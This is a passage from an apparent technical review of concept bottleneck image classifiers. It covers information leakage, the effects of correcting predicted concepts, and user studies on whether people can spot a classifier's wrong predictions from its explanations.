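A low CTL doesn't prove that the model uses its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average CTL scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the prediction.

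### Hard concepts and information penalties

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the class layer independently, on true concept values. With a cut-off of 0.5, both sparrows get a 1 for "striped wing" and the difference disappears. A cut-off of 0.7 would preserve it, but the model would then mark every clay-coloured sparrow as lacking striped wings, an error anyone could see from the photograph. Rounded scores can therefore carry extra information about the class only through visible concept errors. Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL close to zero for such hard models on every dataset they tried.

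The price is accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report 64.4% on CUB for a hard, independently trained model and 70.8% for a soft, jointly trained one. They propose a penalty that is meant to limit leakage without this loss. With $X$ for the image, $Z$ for the network's latent vector, $C$ for the concept scores and $Y$ for the class, training maximises

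$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C).$$

The scores should thus keep what helps to predict the class and discard other details of the image. The table gives their CUB results for the version of the penalty that estimates $I(X; C)$ directly. IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to respond well to interventions. Concept accuracy was between 95% and 96% throughout.

| Model | Species accuracy | With penalty | OIS (lower is better) | With penalty |
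|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 65.5% | 4.31 | 2.56 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.07 |

The accuracy gains are consistent, but the evidence on leakage is weak. OIS gives the hard, independent model a worse score than the soft model with the penalty, although the hard model can leak almost nothing. The penalty also may not work as intended. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary bottleneck models shared less information with the image than the penalised versions did, and they suggest that the ordinary models discard useful details along with useless ones. Their baselines are also weak, since Koh and colleagues' joint model had reached 80.1% accuracy on the same bird dataset in 2020.

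### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. A model without leakage can be accurate only if its concepts cover everything in the image that matters to the class, and real concept lists rarely do. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. An animal classifier restricted to a list that omits scales, for example, will be bad at recognising reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that users will not accept a large loss of accuracy, so the missing information has to reach the class layer somehow.

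On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation is divided into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it doesn't. $R$ denotes all the remainders together, $C$ the true concepts, $\hat{C}$ their representations, and $-i$ "all except concept $i$".

- **Sufficiency:** $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. The remainders contain everything in the image that helps to predict the class and that the true concepts leave out.
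- **Localization:** $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The part that an intervention changes contributes what the true concept would contribute. (The location here is inside the representation, not in the photograph.)

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

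This class loss is computed after software has set every concept to its true value. If interventions change only the concept part and the class layer is flexible enough, minimising this loss is mathematically equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and that using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

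The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model had 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones, which gave it ample capacity for leakage. With the extra loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage. Its concept scores were almost as good, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. Its classification accuracy also rose as software replaced predicted concepts with true ones.

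Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two class layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. This is good evidence that the hybrid used the concepts sensibly, but little evidence of how much the other 500 units mattered. Many small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and most of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably came from the other units.

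In this defence, Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding usefully to interventions when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that benign leakage does not guarantee that interventions work, because that also depends on the class layer, and that nobody can yet optimise localisation directly in most models. Leakage can also make interventions fail on unfamiliar kinds of images and help a model learn misleading shortcuts, which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts but regards, in the case of shortcuts, as a problem of neural networks in general.

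Parisini and colleagues dispute that successful interventions show leakage is harmless. Training for concept embedding models often includes interventions, in which software selects the vector for each concept's true value. This can add extra information about the class to the vector that a correct intervention will select. The correct vectors predicted the class better than the incorrect ones on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. Accuracy may therefore rise after an intervention partly because of leakage, so the rise doesn't show whether the model reasons from the concept.

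### What a reader can still infer

If the concepts are hard (each marked only as present or absent) and the class layer is a single set of weights, the listed contributions add up exactly to the class score. When the species is wrong but every concept is right, the error must come from the weights or from something missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. Although the listed contributions can't account for the bird's true species, they do account for the model's prediction, even a wrong one, which is what an overseer has to judge.

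With benign leakage, the reader can still compare each concept with the photograph and learn part of the reason for the prediction. But a full set of correct concepts is weaker evidence that the predicted species is right, because the prediction may have depended on information outside the listed concepts. In the bird experiment, two models with nearly identical concept quality differed by 26 points in accuracy, and a reader could not have told from their concept scores which one to trust.

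A hybrid model with a single-layer classifier could at least display how much the unlisted information contributed. Its score for class $k$ splits into two sums,

$$s_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\hat{c}_i + \sum_j v_{kj}\,r_j,$$

one over the named concepts and one over the unlabelled units $r_j$, with $w$ and $v$ as their weights. If the second sum decides between the two leading species, the listed concepts are not the reason for the choice. Concept embedding models offer no such simple split, because each concept's vector mixes the concept with everything else it carries.

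## Correcting a concept to change one prediction

A person can replace a predicted concept value and have the model recalculate the class, which researchers call an intervention. An intervention affects only the prediction for that image.

In the three-concept example, the model gave a song sparrow's striped chest a score of 0.1 and chose the clay-coloured sparrow by 3.0 points to 2.0. Suppose a user sees the stripes and changes the 0.1 to 1. The part of the network that reads the image does not run again. Only the class layer recalculates:

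$$s_{\text{clay}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 1 \times (-3) = 0.3$$

$$s_{\text{song}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 4.7$$

Softmax now gives the song sparrow a probability of 99%. With a single layer of weights, anyone can work out the effect of an edit in advance. Changing concept $j$ from $\hat{c}_j$ to $\tilde{c}_j$ changes the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ by

$$(w_{kj} - w_{lj})(\tilde{c}_j - \hat{c}_j).$$

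Correcting the chest concept shifts the scores by 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 points in the song sparrow's favor, turning its deficit of 1.0 into a lead of 4.4. Any corrected value above about 0.27 would have changed the predicted species.

A true correction can also make the prediction worse. The bird's wing is striped, so the user might first raise that concept from 0.8 to 1. This changes the song sparrow's lead by −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, and if the user stops there, the probability of the wrong species rises from 73% to 80%. Correcting the chest as well would still produce the right answer.

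### Corrections from an oracle

Koh and colleagues simulated human corrections with software that replaced predicted concept values with the dataset's true labels, which is known as oracle intervention. For knee x-rays, the software corrected concepts in a fixed order worked out on separate images. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because most of the true labels came from a single radiologist, they thought that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would require more careful studies with people.

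Correcting concepts was more complicated for birds, because the sequential and joint models pass raw scores to the class layer and no raw score obviously means "present". The software set present concepts to the 95th percentile of the training scores and absent ones to the 5th. It corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept, and it skipped parts of the bird that the photograph did not show. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the software corrected several groups of concepts, partly because it picked the groups at random.

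The bird results probably overstate what a person could achieve. The concept labels describe the species, so the oracle gives the model information about the correct species even when the individual bird doesn't match the labels. Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic because the experiment assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

The benefit also depended on how the model was trained. The independent model had slightly higher error than the others with no corrections, but the lowest error when all ten knee concepts were corrected. Its class layer was the only one trained on true concept values, so corrections gave it the kind of input it had seen in training. In the joint knee model with a very low weight on concept errors, corrections made predictions worse.

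The type of class layer also mattered. Replacing the knee model's three-layer class network with a single layer of weights made corrections less effective, though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. This is inconvenient for oversight because the single layer is the version whose contributions a person can add up.

Oracle corrections still produce gains in newer models. On ImageNet, raising the scores of concepts that an object detector had found, as Shi and colleagues also did with birds, increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. The edits corrected 41.1% of the wrong predictions and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. Because right predictions were far more common, accuracy gained about 7.5 percentage points from the corrections and lost about 2.2 from the new errors. Here too, the detector's list of concepts may have depended on the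 correct class.

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, corrected every wrong concept in models that tell malignant from benign growths. AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications, and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. In the nodule dataset, radiologists' ratings supplied both the malignancy label and most of the concepts, so the corrections brought in opinions close to the label. This may explain the larger gain for nodules.

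### Choosing what to correct

Unlike an oracle, a person has limited time to answer questions. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary bird model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68% accuracy to 90%. That means checking almost half of CUB's 28 concept groups.

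The software can save effort by suggesting which concept to check. A common rule picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Singhi and colleagues found that this worked much better than picking at random, but it leaves confident mistakes until late. In the sparrow example, it would pick the wing, at 0.8, before the chest, at 0.1, starting with the harmful correction. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared several such rules and found that their performance varied considerably with the effort each correction takes, the training method and the data. A rule that works well on birds may therefore do badly in a clinic.

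Another way is to get more out of each answer. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting "white wing" leaves the score for "white belly" alone, although the two often occur together. Singhi and colleagues add a small network $v$ that updates the remaining concepts after every correction. If $S$ is the set of concepts the user has corrected and $\tilde{c}$ the current list of values, the new value of concept $i$ is

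$$u_i = \begin{cases} \tilde{c}_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ v_i(\tilde{c}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The user's answers therefore stay fixed. Developers train the network on simulated sequences of corrections, using the same concept labels as the bottleneck, and can add it to a finished model.

With this realignment, the bird model reached 93.9% accuracy after about 16 corrections instead of about 24. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, accuracy reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. On celebrity photographs, where the labelled concepts carry too little information about the class, the ordinary model stayed below 38% even with every concept corrected.

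Some of the gain on birds may come from the species-level labels, since a few answers can nearly identify the species, which determines the remaining concept labels. Realignment also works best when corrections follow the order used in training. A network trained with the uncertainty rule did notably worse on randomly ordered corrections than one trained on random orders, and users will choose their own order. If a user gives a wrong answer, the network could spread the mistake to related concepts.

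*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of concepts a person has to read. It consults a model's concept predictions one at a time, choosing those that best separate cases with different diagnoses. The concept predictor can abstain when its uncertainty is too high, and ReCAP then removes concepts that made no difference to the diagnosis. Across five medical datasets, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method rested on at least one wrong concept. ReCAP lowered this to 9.6% and used fewer than half as many concepts. For anyone checking a prediction by its concepts, the earlier figure means that a correct diagnosis often comes with a wrong concept.

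### Partial corrections that do harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often true corrections make predictions worse, as the wing correction did. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that software has set to their true values, and $R_S$ the model's average loss afterwards. The harm is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

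where $R_\varnothing$ is the average loss before any correction. A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse on average. Harm after correcting only some concepts is the more practical concern, since few people will check a list of 50.

This study used hybrid models, in which correcting a concept leaves the unlabelled units unchanged. The class layer may have learned to combine those units with the model's usual concept errors, so correcting a concept can create a combination that never occurred in training.

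Verghese and colleagues prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localization, do not rule out harm. They construct cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concepts raises the loss by any chosen amount. The proof does not establish how common such cases are.

To find out, they drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and trained three hybrids on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. For the ordinary hybrids, average loss was 0.0198 higher after all 50 corrections than before any. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training loss, which rewards good predictions when every concept is correct, the full set of corrections lowered average loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at least once.

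Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for harmful single steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one image after the corrections in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if the next correction helps or makes no difference. With the penalty, the share of orders that passed through a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the largest harm along the way fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

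The figure of 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every sequence of 50 corrections in which loss rose at any point, however slightly, and the largest rises were small. The corrections were also made in random order, whereas a person would probably start with an obvious mistake. But the losses are averaged over many photographs, so the harm in a single case could be much larger. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what distinguishes the species.

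### Corrections from a fallible person

*Measuring What Matters* simulated people who make mistakes. Its images show computer-generated robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents, and a known rule determines the type from body parts such as the head, feet and knees. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model after corrections from three sources: the true labels, a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and a large language model that looked at the image. The complete concept list has every concept in the rule. The incomplete list replaces foot shape with the six kinds of foot seen in training, although the test robots include ten kinds.

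| Concept list | Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | True labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete | Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Complete | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete | True labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete | Simulated expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |

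With the complete list, the simulated expert helped most when it answered only one question. Further answers lowered accuracy, probably because they replaced predictions that were already right. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but it did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. A person's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be, because they need to be right where the classifier is wrong.

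With the incomplete list, even perfect corrections left the model less accurate than the ordinary network. About 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was not on the list, so no correction could describe their feet.

Corrections reduced accuracy most when software had also labelled the concepts for training. With labels from CLIP, replacing all the uncertain predictions with the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own scores to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, so the class layer must have depended on extra information leaked through the exact scores.

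A design choice that looks reasonable can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. The detector could not recognise knees, so a developer might prevent the class layer from giving knees a negative weight. This made the model more accurate before corrections, but it reduced the gain from correcting every concept from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2.

A second benchmark measures whether corrections are worth the effort. The model checks images of completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It must be correct on 99% of the boards it decides, and it refers the rest to a person, who verifies some or all of the concepts. On blurry images, the standard bottleneck decided 58.8% of the boards alone. The share decided rose to 70.6% when the person verified up to three concepts on each referred board, and to 88.5% when they verified all of them.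 After subtracting the share of concepts the person had to verify, the work saved was 66.6% in both cases.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared model designs on images of birds, animals and faces, and found that the designs that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones.

### What an oracle takes for granted

Oracle experiments measure how much a model could gain from an ideal corrector. They assume four things about the person:

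- They know the true value of each concept, even if the bird's tail is hidden or the x-ray is blurred.
- They notice which concepts are wrong. Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge that their simulation assumes this.
- They have time to make all the corrections, such as 13 for each bird photograph.
- They give the concepts roughly the same weight as the model does. Otherwise an edit they consider decisive may leave the class unchanged or push it the wrong way.

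Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested the first assumption in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. They asked 89 crowd workers to describe two birds each, using all 28 groups of CUB attributes. The workers could divide their answer between several options, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. About half the photographs were ones the concept models usually got wrong.

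Most workers judged their own certainty reasonably well, but a few judged it very badly. As a group, they gave unlikely attributes too little probability and likely ones too much, often rounding to 0 or 100. Some of these errors may be accurate descriptions of the image, because Collins and colleagues checked the answers against labels for the whole species rather than for each image.

They then used the workers' answers as interventions on concept embedding models, which handled them poorly. Some uncertain answers corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a correct prediction wrong. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the problem but did not remove it, and in simulations too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

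Even a simple expression of doubt is hard to convert into a number that a model can use. The people who first labelled CUB could mark an answer as "probably". Collins and colleagues replaced that word with a number, and the models' accuracy sometimes changed dramatically depending on the number they chose. In the sparrow example, entering 0.6 for the striped chest gives the song sparrow a probability of 88%, while entering 0.2 leaves the wrong species ahead.

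The crowd workers never saw a model's predictions, so the experiment tested the quality of their answers but not whether they would have noticed a wrong prediction.

### Skin doctors and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to intervene. They ran one study with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology, and another with 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students. In both studies, people could use a slider beside each concept to change its value between 0 and 1, and the model's prediction updated immediately.

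The clinicians each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It was 88.5% accurate on its test set but only 70% on the ten study images. All the clinicians had the sliders, and half also had heatmaps.

Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who had heatmaps made 11 changes in total.

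When clinicians left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was only 70% accurate. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy. But clinicians may simply have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with the model about as often as it is right also doesn't guarantee agreeing in the right cases. The edits did not increase agreement, since clinicians agreed with the model's final diagnosis 65.6% of the time as well.

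Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not (p = 0.46). With 12 participants, the study could have missed a sizeable effect.

The lay participants played 15 games of Blackjack, the first without help and the rest with a model that suggested a move. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide. One model was 98.9% accurate. They made the other less accurate, at 81.3%, by training it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design. The eight groups of 13 players differed in which model they used and what they saw.

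Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them. They made 243 changes on only about 60 moves in 728 games. Again, few of the changes (29) altered the model's suggestion. Almost two-thirds were made with the less accurate model.

The table gives the average share of correct moves. In the first game, without the model, it was 74.4%.

| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
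| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with heatmaps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with heatmaps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or players who had them but didn't use them (p = 0.195).

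The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. The text describes a trend towards higher accuracy among players who intervened, but the results table gives them a total of 83.3%, against 84.7% for those who did not. The two totals are probably swapped. All four groups that used the sliders averaged at least 83.4%, so their combined average cannot be 83.3%.

Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they intervened and 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret this significant difference as increased trust, but part of it comes from how they counted agreement. A move counted if it matched any suggestion the model made before, during or after the edits, so players who changed the suggestion had more chances to match it. When only the final suggestion is counted, agreement after an intervention falls to 83.3%.

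Furby and colleagues also repeated the oracle test with the values that people had entered. Edits by clinicians and by Blackjack players with the less accurate model generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy. Yet the model's class predictions mostly stayed the same or got worse, and improved only for the less accurate Blackjack model. They attribute this to people and models weighing concepts differently. For example, a player may follow a different strategy from the one in the training data.

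Some of the bad results may be due to curiosity. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 160 of the players' 243 as adjustments rather than corrections, because people had moved a slider repeatedly or left it at an intermediate value. A player might tell the model that the dealer has a ten, without believing it, to see how the prediction changes. Such an edit can make the prediction worse but still teach the person something about the model.

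Bogani and colleagues also criticise the design because intermediate values are hard to interpret for concepts that are either true or false, and because Blackjack is not a typical use for these models. All the clinicians had concepts and sliders, so the study cannot show whether either helped them, or whether the model did.

Comparing players who used the sliders with players who ignored them can also mislead, because players chose whether to use them and the keener ones may have played better anyway. Comparing players by what they were given is safer. With the accurate model and no heatmaps, players who had sliders scored 83.8% if they used them and 86.6% if they did not, while players who could only read the concepts scored 91.0%.

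## Whether lay users can tell right predictions from wrong ones

People have to suspect that a prediction is wrong before they can correct it. Experiments on whether explanations help them do this use several tasks, and a good result on one task may be weak evidence of a good result on another.

In an agreement task, a person sees one prediction with its explanation and says whether they believe the prediction. The task is informative only if some predictions are wrong, because someone who believes everything will agree with every correct prediction.

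*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one output prediction task, in which participants study five examples, then predict a classifier's output for seven new images. Participants did worse with uninformative explanations than with none. But someone could predict every output correctly without recognizing any of the classifier's errors, since predicting that it will output "Brewer's sparrow" doesn't require knowing whether the bird is one.

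In a distinction task, the person sees explanations for several possible answers and tries to pick the correct answer. The task tests error detection if the model's own answer is sometimes wrong.

### Which predictions people believed

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used all of these tasks in the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. It ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, and also tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. Most of the studies used CUB birds. The screen left out the species names, so workers had to judge the explanation instead of relying on what they knew about birds.

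In the agreement task, each worker judged five right and five wrong predictions in random order, on a four-point scale from "confident prediction is incorrect" to "confident prediction is correct". Before judging predictions from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, workers rated how similar each prototype looked to its matched region. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers hid the models' similarity scores to avoid influencing these ratings. They also reran the heatmap studies with three example photographs of the predicted species, because prototype explanations already include training photographs.

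| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM with example photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 points |
| BagNet with example photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 points |

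Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They told right predictions from wrong ones slightly better with ProtoPNet than with plain heatmaps, but this advantage disappeared once the heatmap users also had photographs to compare. Much of ProtoPNet's benefit to lay users may therefore come from seeing pictures of the predicted species.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias: given an explanation, people tend to believe the prediction. The experiment can't show that the explanations caused this, because no group judged the predictions without one. (Without species names, such a group would have had nothing to go on.)

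When workers had to mark the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's path, only 52.8% of their judgements were right, which is not significantly better than guessing. This was not because decision trees confused them, since they correctly answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple tree for classifying fruit.

### Choosing among four species

In the distinction task, workers saw explanations for four species and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

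| Explanation | Correct species chosen, model right | Correct species chosen, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested |

Grad-CAM's large advantage over the prototype models probably comes partly from how its heatmaps were displayed. The four heatmaps shared one colour scale, so the strongest colours hinted at which species the model favoured, while ProtoPNet's users had no scores. Choosing the most strongly coloured map works well only when the model is right. Consistent with this, when the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users could identify the species it had predicted 53.6% of the time, but the true species only 26.4% of the time.

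In the study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, each worker saw only four photographs for ProtoPNet because its explanations took so long to read. ProtoTree's users made the last two decisions in the tree themselves, which led to one of four species. For both models, the study used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so the 54.5% and 33.8% measure how often people arrived at the model's own answer, not how often they would have overruled a wrong one.

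### What people counted as similar

Workers' similarity ratings had almost no relation to ProtoTree's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between images, so the study used rank correlations, which were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. A negative value here means that people and the model agreed, apparently because the model's best match has rank 1. Neither value was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), but those p-values are what a comparison of only ten points would give, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The evidence of a mismatch is good for ProtoTree but weak for ProtoPNet.

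The workers used the explanations as the designers intended, looking for a likeness and believing the predictions where they found one. With ProtoPNet, they rated matches 2.9 out of 4 on average when they went on to believe the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. But they often found a likeness in wrong predictions too. The argument that explanations support control depends on users seeing something wrong when the model errs, which lay users looking at birds often did not.

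Workers still wanted the explanations. Across all 19 studies, a model without explanations had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate on average before workers would prefer it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds. For high-risk uses such as self-driving cars, it had to be 10.9 points more accurate.

### Objections to the rating questions

Davoodi and colleagues argue that HIVE's detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, because people disagree about what the points on a rating scale mean. They add that the workers probably didn't know the small differences between 200 bird species. They also criticise HIVE for keeping the overly broad boxes around the patches, and for hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by species, which showed people something different from what the model computes.

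The objection to rating scales applies mainly to the similarity ratings. For the belief percentages, people only had to decide whether the prediction was right, and whether a bird belongs to the predicted species has a definite answer. The workers' ignorance of birds limits who the results describe, but lay users are also ignorant of birds, and explanations are partly meant to help them.

The hidden scores are a more serious problem, because a user who sees low or closely matched scores might suspect that something is wrong. HIVE did not test this, and neither did Davoodi and colleagues, whose workers saw the scores but only had to guess the model's prediction.

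### One thousand predictions

Suppose a ProtoPNet with 90% accuracy classifies 1,000 photographs, and people reject its predictions at the rates found in the agreement task. They would reject 46 of the 100 wrong predictions and 241 (26.8%) of the 900 right ones, so the model would be right in about 84% of the rejected cases. If people replaced every rejected prediction with their own answer, they would improve overall accuracy only if they were right in more than 84% of those cases.

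More generally, if the model's accuracy is $a$, and people reject a share $r$ of its right predictions and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, their own accuracy in the rejected cases has to exceed

$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.268}{0.9 \times 0.268 + 0.1 \times 0.464} \approx 0.84.$$

A crowd worker choosing among 200 species will not come close to this threshold. The threshold rises with the model's accuracy, because a more accurate model makes more right predictions that the worker could reject by mistake.

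Rejected predictions would still be wrong more often than accepted ones, at about 16% compared with 7.5%. An expert who reviewed the 288 rejected photographs would find 46 errors, compared with about 29 in 288 photographs picked at random.

These calculations assume that the rates carry over from an experiment in which half the predictions were wrong, but they may not carry over when errors are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 10% of the items were targets and the average participant missed more than half of them. People overseeing a 90% accurate model might likewise reject fewer predictions, whether right or wrong. They would then catch fewer than 46 errors but also reject fewer right answers, so the 84% threshold could rise or fall.

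### Newer prototype methods

In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar agreement task with newer methods and 60 people per dataset. EPIC adds prototypes to a trained network without changing its predictions. InfoDisent, an earlier method, puts a new classification layer on a trained network.

| Explanation and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
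|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% |

InfoDisent did slightly better than ProtoPNet in HIVE, with a difference of 23 points on birds. With EPIC, people believed the wrong bird predictions more often than the right ones. Borycki and colleagues emphasise that users were confident in EPIC's correct predictions, but acknowledge that users had trouble identifying the incorrect ones. In a second task, people saw explanations for the model's top two classes and guessed which one the model had chosen. On birds, they were right 55% of the time with EPIC and 64.7% with InfoDisent, where chance is 50%.

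Some recent work doesn't test whether users can detect errors. The user study in *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity between prototypes and images and to choose which of two explanations matched an image better. Scores on these questions could be high even if people believed every wrong prediction.

### Matching patches between photographs

The most favourable results for part-based explanations come from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. Their classifiers have no learned prototypes and compare the new photograph directly with training photographs. The one that helped people most, CHM-Corr, works as follows:

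1. It finds the 50 training photographs whose latent vectors are closest to that of the new one.
2. It divides the new photograph into 49 patches, and a separate network finds the corresponding patch in each of the 50 candidates.
3. It scores each candidate by the summed similarity of its five best pairs among the patches that matter most.
4. It reorders the candidates by this score and predicts the most common species among the top 20.

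The explanation displays up to five of the photographs that counted as votes for the predicted species, with coloured boxes linking the five pairs of patches. The classifier uses these pairs in its computation, and there are few enough for a person to check.

About 60 people used each kind of explanation. They saw the predicted species, six pictures of that species and the model's confidence, then accepted or rejected the prediction. Half of the predictions were wrong. The table gives the results on birds. (The paper does not state the 96.3%, which follows from its other figures.)

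| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Photographs with matched patches (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

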